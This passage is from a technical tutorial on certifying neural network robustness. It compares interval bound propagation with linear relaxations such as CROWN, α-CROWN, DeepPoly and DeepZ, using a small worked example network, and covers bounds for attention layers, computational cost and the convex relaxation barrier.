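| ℓ∞ | [−2, 2] | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | [−1.41, 1.41] | −1.33 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| ℓ1 | [−1, 1] | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

### Where the loss arises

The bound of −2.5 assumes that h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 0 at the same input. But h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2 on the square, so counting it as 4 lowers the bound by 2. The sum equals 2 only where x₁ = 1, and h₃ is 1 there, so counting h₃ as 0 lowers the bound by another 1. These two errors account for the whole gap between −2.5 and 0.5.

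Both are cases of the dependency problem. When a variable occurs several times in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate variable. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, subtracting the interval [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1].

The ReLU contributes to the looseness of the bounds. For the first neuron, IBP allows every pair of an input from [−2, 2] and an output from [0, 2], including an input of −2 with an output of 2. In the framework of Salman and colleagues, IBP replaces the bent line of the ReLU with a rectangle, which is larger than the triangle.

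Linear layers alone can make an IBP bound loose, however. Take the box around the rotated inputs in the previous section, with x₁ between 0.866 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Every neuron is on throughout this box, and the margin is at least 0.5. IBP puts h₁ and h₂ in [0.366, 1.5] and h₃ in [0.866, 1], which gives a margin bound of 1.5 + 0.866 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.634. The input x₂ enters h₁ with a plus sign and h₂ with a minus sign, so it cancels in their sum, but IBP counts its radius of 0.5 twice. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that, of the relaxations they consider, only IBP is inexact on linear layers.

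### How the loss grows with depth

The effect of depth is easiest to see without any ReLUs. Suppose a layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so the square's true radius doubles every two layers. IBP doubles the radius at every layer, because each row of |W| sums to 2. After 20 layers the true radius is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the interval radius is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which is 1,024 times too large. Each layer turns the square by 45 degrees, and IBP draws a larger upright box around the tilted square, which the next layer tilts again.

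*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. For a stack of linear layers, the exact radius of the output is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε and the IBP radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε. The exact radius can be smaller because multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets terms of opposite sign cancel. For two layers, the radii are equal if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer have the same sign. Non-negative weights meet this condition, but the example network does not, because its paths from x₂ to h₁ + h₂ have opposite signs.

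Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a tightness of 1 means the IBP bounds are exact. With random Gaussian weights, a sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. The tightness of two layers joined by d hidden neurons is therefore about √(π/2d), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Each further pair of layers multiplies the upper limit on tightness by another factor of this form, so six layers at least 500 neurons wide have a tightness below 0.0002. These figures are for linear networks, but tightness also fell exponentially with depth in random ReLU networks.

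Ordinary training doesn't fix this. A small CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks of radius 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001, so its intervals were about a thousand times too wide. Mao and colleagues measured this on boxes so small that no neuron switches on or off, so all of the excess width came from the linear layers. The same architecture trained on its own IBP bounds reached a tightness of 0.80 but was less accurate.

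### Interval universal approximation

The looseness depends on the weights, and Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that suitable weights can make it arbitrarily small. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and let δ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set, the lower limit that IBP computes is within δ of the true minimum of f on B, and the upper limit is within δ of the true maximum. If B is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function.

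The classical theorem is not enough because IBP can give very different intervals for two networks that compute the same function. One example is the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0 after that. Both 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) compute it. For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1], but IBP bounds the first network by 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. For the second, IBP bounds ReLU(x) by [0, 2] and 1 − ReLU(x) by [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU maps this to [0, 1], which is exact.

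The proof uses this kind of clipping on a large scale:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. The function is then its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, find the grid boxes on which f lies above the slice, and build a bump for each of them, which is a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid point.
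3. Add up the bumps for a slice and clip the sum at 1. If B lies inside one of the grid boxes, that bump alone contributes exactly 1. The other bumps may contribute an interval as wide as [0, 36], but clipping turns [1, 37] into [1, 1].

For a given box B, the slices well below the minimum of f are computed as exactly 1, and those well above the maximum as exactly 0. The slices in between actually vary from 0 to 1 on B. Only two slices near each end can be wrong, by δ/2 each, so neither bound is off by more than δ.

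So if a robust classifier exists, there is also a network close to it whose robustness IBP can prove, wherever the margin exceeds the tolerance. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to build one. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, even a grid with two points along each axis has 2³⁰⁷² points. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to other activations, including the sigmoid and tanh. They also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can build such networks in general, even given a robust network to copy.

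### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict the approximation theorem. Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. Such classifiers exist, and one of them is

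f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

But no ReLU network of any size allows IBP to prove all three labels at every radius below 1.

For this f, IBP gives exact bounds around the two outer points. Around 0, each ReLU's output lies in [0, ε], so the lower bound is 1 − 2ε and the proof fails for ε ≥ 0.5.

The general proof considers a classifier that is robust at every radius below 1. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at several points, there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around those points whose IBP interval also contains that output. Applied to −1 and 1, this gives an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 for which IBP cannot exclude zero. IBP therefore also fails at any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover [a, b].

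The crucial step in the proof concerns addition. If two inputs produce different pairs of numbers with the same sum, the midpoint of the two pairs also has that sum and lies strictly inside the box around them. In the example, x = −1 and x = 1 give the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the two ReLUs. Their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) makes the output zero, and it already belongs to the box that IBP computes at ε = 0.5. Induction over the layers extends the argument back to the input of any ReLU network. The argument requires a function that both rises and falls. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) shows that any piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls can be represented by a network for which IBP is exact.

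The two theorems don't conflict, because the first allows an error of δ and the second allows none. A steeper version of the same classifier shows how they fit together. For a slope s of at least 1, let t = 1 − 1/s and

f(x) = 1 − s·ReLU(x − t) − s·ReLU(−x − t).

This function is also zero at −1 and 1, and IBP proves that it is positive on every interval centered at 0 with radius below 1 − 1/(2s). This bound is 0.95 for s = 10 and 0.995 for s = 100. Steeper networks bring it as close to 1 as desired, but none reaches 1.

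Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. It is weak evidence for that explanation, because the theorem does not cover applications that fix the radius even slightly short of the halfway point. The hardness result of Wang and colleagues seems closer to the practical problem of finding a suitable network of reasonable size.

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues rules out fixed smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up) are spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, IBP cannot certify them all at radius α for any such network. For a radius of 0.5, that is 9 points. Each change of label forces the function to turn, which takes more neurons, and a neuron that switches on as the input increases stays on for all larger inputs. The interval radii of these neurons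 add up even where their slopes cancel. A second hidden layer can clip the accumulated interval, as in the approximation theorem.

Rounding removes the three-point obstacle too. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute with the finite set of numbers a computer can store. They proved that for any target function rounded to those numbers, there is a network whose IBP bounds exactly match the rounded function's minimum and maximum on every box in the input range. The proof by Mirman and colleagues doesn't apply to these networks because it relies on continuity and exact addition, which floating-point arithmetic lacks.

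## Replacing each activation with straight-line bounds

Interval bound propagation fails on the example network partly because it drops the connection between each neuron's output and its input. Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by drawing one straight line below each activation and one above it. It substitutes these lines back through the layers until it has a single linear function of the input that lies below the margin. The dual norm formula then gives the lowest value of that function on the perturbation set.

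### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron, l and u its pre-activation bounds, and h = ReLU(z) its output. A stable neuron is already linear and needs no relaxation. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the graph of h is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and three inequalities hold along it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower bounds, 0 and z, hold because ReLU(z) is the larger of the two. The upper bound is the straight line through the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It holds because ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points.

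Together the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every corner lies on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the whole triangle, which is therefore the graph's convex hull. For z between −2 and 2 its area is 2, while the rectangle that IBP uses has an area of 8. The triangle is the best convex set for one neuron at a time, as Salman and colleagues stress, but not for a whole layer or network. For many networks, even the tightest bound built from triangles stays well below the true margin.

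### Verification as a linear program

Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns verification into a linear program, which Wong and Kolter (2017) wrote out in full in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. The variables are the input and the values z and h of every neuron. The constraints are the box around the original input, the equations of the linear layers, and the triangles. The objective is the margin against one rival class, so an image with ten possible classes needs nine programs.

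For the example network on the square of radius 1, the inputs of h₁ and h₂ range over [−2, 2], so both neurons have an upper line of ½z + 1. Minimising 1.5 + h₃ − h₁ − h₂ pushes h₁ and h₂ up and h₃ down, so the only triangle constraints that matter are

h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≥ x₁.

Adding the bounds on h₁ and h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, and x₂ drops out. The lowest margin in the program is therefore the minimum of −0.5 − x₁ + max(0, x₁), which is −0.5. One point where this occurs is the origin, with h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, although all three neurons in the real network output zero there.

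The improvement over intervals can be much larger in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter took a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons and let each input vary by up to 0.05. One of its outputs ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and the region allowed by the triangles closely matched the true region. The interval bounds for the same output were −11.68 and 13.47.

The obstacle is computing time. The triangles need l and u for every neuron, and getting the tightest values means solving two more linear programs per neuron, in a network that may have millions of neurons. Salman and colleagues solved such programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

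### One line below and one line above

A cheaper relaxation keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower inequalities with one:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

For 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the line αz never rises above the ReLU, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU at z = u, and a negative slope would put it above the ReLU at z = l.

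*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) allows only one lower line because, with two, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially as the analysis moves through the network. Every unstable neuron would offer a choice of two replacements, so ten such neurons would allow 1,024 combinations. With one line on each side, a linear function of a layer's outputs always turns into one linear function of the layer's inputs.

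### Substituting back to the input

The margin starts out as a linear function of the last hidden layer. The calculation then proceeds as follows.

1. For each unstable neuron, look at the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, a smaller h lowers the margin, so replace h with its lower line αz. If the coefficient is negative, a larger h lowers the margin, so replace h with its upper line. A stable neuron needs no choice, since h is exactly z or exactly 0.
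2. Replace each z with the linear layer that produces it, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat both steps for the layer before, until only the input remains. This gives a vector a and a number b with margin ≥ a·x + b for every x in the perturbation set.
4. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the dual norm formula puts the lowest value of the right-hand side at a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖*.

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) named this procedure CROWN and proved that it gives a valid bound for networks of any depth and every ℓp norm.

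The method improves on interval arithmetic because collecting the terms in step 2 lets contributions of opposite sign cancel. The bounds are exact when the network has only linear layers or when all its neurons are stable. For example, on the box around the rotated inputs, substitution gives the exact minimum of 0.5, whereas IBP gave −0.634.

### The example network in three norms

On the square of radius 1, the margin 1.5 + h₃ − h₁ − h₂ has a positive coefficient on h₃ and negative ones on h₁ and h₂. Substituting the lower line for h₃ and the upper lines for the others gives

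m ≥ 1.5 + αx₁ − (½(x₁ + x₂) + 1) − (½(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = −0.5 − (1 − α)x₁.

Since x₁ can be as large as 1, the bound is −1.5 + α, which gives −1.5 for α = 0, −1.0 for α = ½ and −0.5 for α = 1. With α = 1 the x₁ terms cancel, and the bound equals the optimum of the full linear program.

On other balls the inputs of h₁ and h₂ have narrower ranges. On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 they lie in [−√2, √2], so each upper line is ½z + √2/2 and

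m ≥ 1.5 − √2 − (1 − α)x₁.

With α = 1, the lower bound on the ℓ2 ball is about 0.086, which is positive, so the ball is certified. On the ℓ1 ball, the same α gives 0.5, the exact minimum.

| Ball of radius 1 | IBP | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 | True minimum | Radii certified with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | −1.33 | −0.91 | −0.41 | 0.086 | 0.5 | below 1.06 |
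| ℓ1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 1.5 |

In ℓ∞ the method certifies half of the true robust radius, twice as much as IBP.

The ℓ2 result is good partly because the network has only two inputs. The lines must hold on each neuron's whole interval, as if every neuron could reach its extreme at once. As Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, the box these intervals form reaches further beyond the ball in higher dimensions, by the same square-root factor that separates the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

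### Pre-activation bounds, layer by layer

The lines for a neuron depend on its bounds l and u. In the first layer, the dual norm gives these bounds exactly. To bound the input of a second-layer neuron, a verifier treats that input as if it were the network's output and substitutes back to x, once for the lower bound and once for the upper bound. The second layer's bounds then determine the lines used to bound the third layer, and so on.

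The worked example that Singh and colleagues use for their verifier, DeepPoly, happens to start with the same h₁ and h₂ on the same square. Its second layer receives p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, and its scores are

score 1 = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) + 1, score 2 = ReLU(q).

The upper lines give p ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2. Setting α = 0 for both first-layer neurons gives p ≥ 0, so the neuron that receives p is stable and ReLU(p) = p. The same substitution gives q ∈ [−2, 2]. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap. If the verifier instead substitutes into the margin, ReLU(q) cancels and leaves p + 1 ≥ 1, so score 1 is always higher.

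With α = 1 for h₁ and h₂, the lower bound on p becomes 2x₁ ≥ −2, so the neuron that receives p is now unstable. If its lower line also has slope 1, the margin bound falls to −1 and the proof fails.

Interval arithmetic alone would have given p ≥ 0, since neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative. A lower line with a positive slope allows negative outputs that a ReLU never produces, so substitution can give looser bounds than IBP for individual neurons. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, avoids this by computing both bounds for a neuron and keeping the tighter one. Tang also describes IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN as one algorithm with different amounts of back-substitution. IBP uses none, CROWN-IBP uses it only for the final margin, and CROWN uses it for every layer.

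### Known methods as choices of α

Several verifiers, developed separately, differ mainly in the slope they use for the lower bound on an unstable ReLU. On the square of radius 1, h₃ has l = −1 and u = 1.

| Method | Lower slope α | α for h₃ | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | u/(u − l) | ½ | −1.0 |
| DeepPoly | 0 if u ≤ −l, otherwise 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
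| α-CROWN | chosen by optimisation | 1 | −0.5 |

CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That area is ½u(u − l) for α = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for α = 1. For h₃ the areas are equal, and the two methods break the tie in opposite ways. The difference between −1.5 and −0.5 comes entirely from this arbitrary choice. In the DeepPoly example, α = 0 worked.

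Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. The same coefficients then serve for the upper and lower bounds, which cuts the computation by about half. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CROWN's rule certified radii 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but it took roughly twice as long.

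*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a verifier that uses the same two parallel lines but works forwards through the network. DeepZ writes every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Together, these expressions describe a zonotope, a type of polytope that is symmetric about its centre. Neurons can share noise symbols, so a linear layer can add and cancel their multiples exactly. Each unstable ReLU adds one new symbol for the gap between its lines.

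In the example network, call the inputs e₁ and e₂. Then

h₁ = ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₃, h₂ = ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½ + ½e₄, h₃ = ½e₁ + ¼ + ¼e₅,

m = 0.75 − ½e₁ − ½e₃ − ½e₄ + ¼e₅.

The lowest value is 0.75 − 1.75 = −1.0, as in the table. The computation needed for each ReLU step grows in proportion to the number of noise symbols. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ verified 97% of the cases they tried on a network of 88,500 hidden neurons at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

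### Tuning α with gradients

A rule that looks at one neuron's area ignores how later layers use that neuron. Moving the square's centre from the origin to (−0.1, 0) makes the effect visible. Now x₁ lies in [−1.1, 0.9], and the inputs of h₁ and h₂ lie in [−2.1, 1.9]. Their upper lines are 0.475z + 0.9975, so

m ≥ −0.495 − (0.95 − α)x₁.

For h₃, u = 0.9 is smaller than −l = 1.1, so CROWN and DeepPoly both choose α = 0, which gives a lower bound of −1.35. Choosing α = 1 gives −0.55. The best value is α = 0.95, which cancels the x₁ term and gives −0.495, the optimum of the linear program.

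Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find such values by gradient ascent, a method now called α-CROWN. At α = 0 the minimum of the right-hand side is at x₁ = 0.9, so the bound rises at a rate of 0.9 as α increases. Beyond α = 0.95 the minimum jumps to x₁ = −1.1, and the bound falls. Each step moves every α in the direction that raises the bound and clips it to the range from 0 to 1, so the bound stays valid. (The paper's formula has a minimum over α where it should have a maximum.) By contrast, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which adds the splitting of neurons into cases, points out that the bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly do not improve with more running time.

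With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α can only match the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN also tunes the slopes that determine the pre-activation bounds, so it can give a tighter bound than a linear program built on the original ones. In the DeepPoly example, α = 1 for h₁ and h₂ gives p the range [−2, 3]. A linear program built on that range lets ReLU(p) reach 1.2 at p = 0. When the optimiser lowers those slopes to 0, the range becomes [0, 3] and the relaxation of ReLU(p) becomes exact. A linear program cannot tune l and u in this way because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

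Xu and colleagues report that the optimised bounds took one or two orders of magnitude less time to compute than linear programming bounds. Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best α, so the optimised bounds may sometimes be slightly looser.

### The same calculation as a dual problem

Wong and Kolter derived the same procedure from the dual of the linear program. In a dual problem every constraint gets a multiplier, which in the diet example was the price of a nutrient. For the example network on the original square, the upper lines of h₁ and h₂ each get a multiplier of 1. A multiplier of 1 on h₃ is split into α for the constraint h₃ ≥ x₁ and 1 − α for the constraint h₃ ≥ 0. Adding up the constraints, each times its multiplier, gives m ≥ −0.5 − (1 − α)x₁, the same line as before. So α is a dual variable, and weak duality gives another proof that every α between 0 and 1 yields a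 sound bound.

For a network of any depth, the dual has the form of a backward pass. It starts from −c, where c holds the margin's coefficients, and multiplies by the transposed weight matrices from the last layer to the first. Call the vector that arrives at a layer of neurons ν̂. At an unstable neuron, the pass multiplies a positive entry by u/(u − l) and a negative entry by α to get ν. Stable neurons pass their entry on unchanged or set it to zero. The bound is

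−(sum of all ν·b) − x₀·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + (sum of l·max(0, ν) over unstable neurons),

where the vectors b are the constants of the linear layers and ν̂₁ is the vector that arrives at the input.

Every part of Wong and Kolter's bound matches backward substitution. The entries of ν̂ are the coefficients with their signs reversed, so a positive entry means a negative coefficient, which needs the upper line, with slope u/(u − l). The terms l·ν are the constants contributed by the upper lines. For balls other than ℓ∞, they replace the ℓ1 norm with the corresponding dual norm.

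On the example network, ν is ½ for h₁ and h₂ and −α for h₃. The vector at the input is (1 − α, 0), and the bound is 1.5 − (1 − α) − 2·½ − 2·½ = −1.5 + α.

Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l) everywhere, as in Fast-Lin, so that the backward pass is linear once the pre-activation bounds are known. Salman and colleagues later proved that, under mild conditions, such a relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so switching to the dual speeds up the calculation but cannot raise the best bound.

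### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Backward substitution needs only one line below and one above, so it works for any activation that has them. Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards (are convex) for negative inputs and downwards (are concave) for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues treat three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, any tangent to the curve between l and u is an upper line, and the chord between the two ends is a lower line.
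- If u ≤ 0, the roles are reversed.
- If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point d ≥ 0, which a binary search finds. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a point d ≤ 0. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the chord takes the line's place.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the two lines are 0.816z + 0.055 and 0.816z − 0.055, which are 0.11 apart. The upper line is tangent to the curve at about z = 0.46. DeepZ also uses parallel lines, but their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, here 0.42, and they are 0.68 apart. The shallower slope keeps the output range at exactly [tanh(−1), tanh(1)], while the steeper lines allow values outside it.

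Max pooling outputs the largest of several inputs z₁, …, z_k. If one input's lower limit is above every other input's upper limit, the output equals that input. Otherwise Salman and colleagues give the linear bounds

max u + Σ(zᵢ − uᵢ) ≤ max zᵢ ≤ max l + Σ(zᵢ − lᵢ),

where max u and max l are the largest upper and lower limits. (The paper prints the lower limits in the right-hand bound with the wrong sign.) The right-hand bound holds because the winning input is its own lower limit plus its own excess, and the other excesses are never negative. These bounds are not the tightest possible. For two inputs in [0, 1] the upper bound is z₁ + z₂, which reaches 2 where the true maximum is 1. The constant 1 is also a valid upper line, and so is any weighted average of the two.

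### Products and softmax in attention

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A product ab is not linear in a and b together, even though neither factor is an activation. The standard relaxation is the McCormick envelope. If a lies in [l_a, u_a] and b in [l_b, u_b], then (a − l_a)(b − l_b) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives a lower bound that is linear in a and b. The other pairs of limits give three more:

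ab ≥ l_b a + l_a b − l_a l_b, ab ≥ u_b a + u_a b − u_a u_b,

ab ≤ l_b a + u_a b − u_a l_b, ab ≤ u_b a + l_a b − l_a u_b.

These four inequalities describe the convex hull of the product on that box. Backward substitution needs one plane on each side. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is a valid lower bound, so the weight is a tunable parameter, like α. Both bounds are loosest at the center of the box, where each is off by a quarter of the product of the two widths. For a and b in [−1, 1], the envelope allows any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0. Halving both widths divides this maximum error by four.

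An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions as a sum of products, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and multiplies the weights by another set of values. Softmax gives position i the weight

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) = 1/(Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

The form on the right is better for bounding. The exponential is convex, and so is the reciprocal for positive inputs, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The differences also let shared terms cancel. For example, if the two scores are s₁ = t + 1 and s₂ = t, with t between 0 and 5, they always differ by 1, so the first weight is always about 0.73. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges, [1, 6] for s₁ and [0, 5] for s₂, has to allow any weight from 0.018 to 0.998.

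Some looseness remains because relaxing each weight separately can lose the fact that the true weights add up to 1. If two weights each range over [0.4, 0.6] and both values are exactly 5, the layer outputs 5, but separate ranges allow anything from 4 to 6. The number of relaxations also grows quickly. For 50 positions and vectors of 64 numbers, one attention head needs 50 × 50 × 64 = 160,000 products for the scores alone. Xu and colleagues mention that automated tools for linear bounds already accept transformers, because these tools apply the backward pass to any network made of operations with known linear bounds.

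### A general method for new activations

Recent networks use smooth activations such as GELU and Swish, and writing good lines for each one by hand takes expert work. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace this with one recipe, SLiR. Pick any slope s for the upper line and shift the line up until it clears the curve. The smallest sufficient shift is

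b(s) = the maximum of f(z) − sz over l ≤ z ≤ u,

and the minimum of the same expression gives the lower line. Every slope yields a sound line, so gradient descent can search over slopes freely, as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

The maximum of the activation minus sz occurs either at an end of the interval or where the curve's slope equals s. For tanh on [−1, 1] with s = 0.8, the candidates are −1, 1 and ±0.48. The largest value of tanh(z) − 0.8z at these points is 0.062, so the upper line is 0.8z + 0.062. For functions such as GELU, where no formula gives the candidates, SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise linear functions. It does this once, before the search starts, and needs only a limit on the activation's steepness to prove the enclosure valid. Kern and colleagues also restrict the slopes to those that occur on the convex hull of the curve, since a line with a slope outside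 that range is never better than one inside it.

They compared SLiR with α-CROWN on convolutional networks for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using 100 images for each activation and 20 optimisation steps per bound. The right column shows the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could certify more.

| Activation | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by SLiR | Survived attack |
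|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 86 | 95 |

SLiR's large gains are on functions that α-CROWN breaks into simpler operations. LiSHT, for example, is h(z) = z·tanh(z), which is never negative. Treating z and tanh(z) as separate numbers and applying a McCormick envelope on [−1, 1] gives a lower bound of −0.76 at z = 0, while SLiR with a slope of 0 gives the exact lower line, h ≥ 0. On sigmoid and tanh, for which α-CROWN has hand-written lines, the two methods certified 33 images each and 20 against 21, respectively. SLiR was slower on both. Even with better lines for LiSHT, neither method certified any images on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255.

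### Cost in passes and memory

Bounding one linear function by substitution takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. To bound a whole layer, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it runs many such passes together as a matrix multiplication. In a network with m layers of n neurons, bounding layer k takes about k multiplications of n × n matrices, each requiring roughly n³ operations. Summed over the layers, the total is of order m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues state. IBP bounds the whole network in about two forward passes. Even so, CROWN bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

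Breaking an activation into many small operations is slow because each operation counts as extra depth, and the computation grows quadratically with depth. In the tests by Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN took 76,707 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network with Mish, which it breaks into many steps, and 16,339 seconds for the one with Swish.

Optimising α takes much longer than computing the bounds once, because each gradient step recomputes them. For the MNIST network with GELU, optimisation raised α-CROWN's total time on four processor cores from 6.7 to 3,488 seconds and the number of certified images from 64 to 70. A verifier therefore saves time by trying the unoptimised bounds on every image and optimising α only where they fail.

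Memory is the tighter limit for large inputs. Bounding a layer requires storing two coefficients for every pair of neuron and input, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. For 2,048 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 12.6 million numbers, or about 50 megabytes at four bytes each. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a layer of 100,000 neurons would need about 120 gigabytes. Wong and Kolter's version needs one pass through the network for each input dimension and another for each unstable neuron, which they called completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images without further approximation.

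A verifier can process a layer in smaller batches, which takes longer, or use more hardware. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) divides the work among several GPUs. Because the calculation is nearly all matrix multiplication, a GPU can also bound many small problems at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports bounding tens of thousands of pieces of the input region at a time, which makes it practical to split a problem that the straight-line bounds alone cannot settle.

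## Why neuron-by-neuron bounds stay loose, and what joint constraints add

On the square of radius 1, the example network's true minimum margin is 0.5, but neither the straight-line bounds nor the linear program built from the triangles can give a lower bound above −0.5. To do better, a verifier needs constraints that involve several neurons jointly.

### One optimum for a whole family of methods

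Fast-Lin, DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and the dual method of Wong and Kolter all compute lower bounds on the optimum of one convex problem, in which each activation is replaced by its own convex hull. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also holds for α-CROWN, as long as linear programs also supply the pre-activation bounds.

Taking the dual of the original network problem, without relaxing it first, does not give a tighter bound than the relaxation. Weak duality holds for non-convex problems, so any choice of dual variables gives a sound bound. But Salman and colleagues proved that the best choice gives exactly the optimum of the relaxed problem.

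The reason is that pricing separates the neurons. In the example network, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the inputs of the three neurons. For any real input x, the brackets below are zero, so we can add them to the margin without changing it:

m + ½(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + ½(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) − (z₃ − x₁) = 1.5 + (½z₁ − h₁) + (½z₂ − h₂) + (h₃ − z₃)

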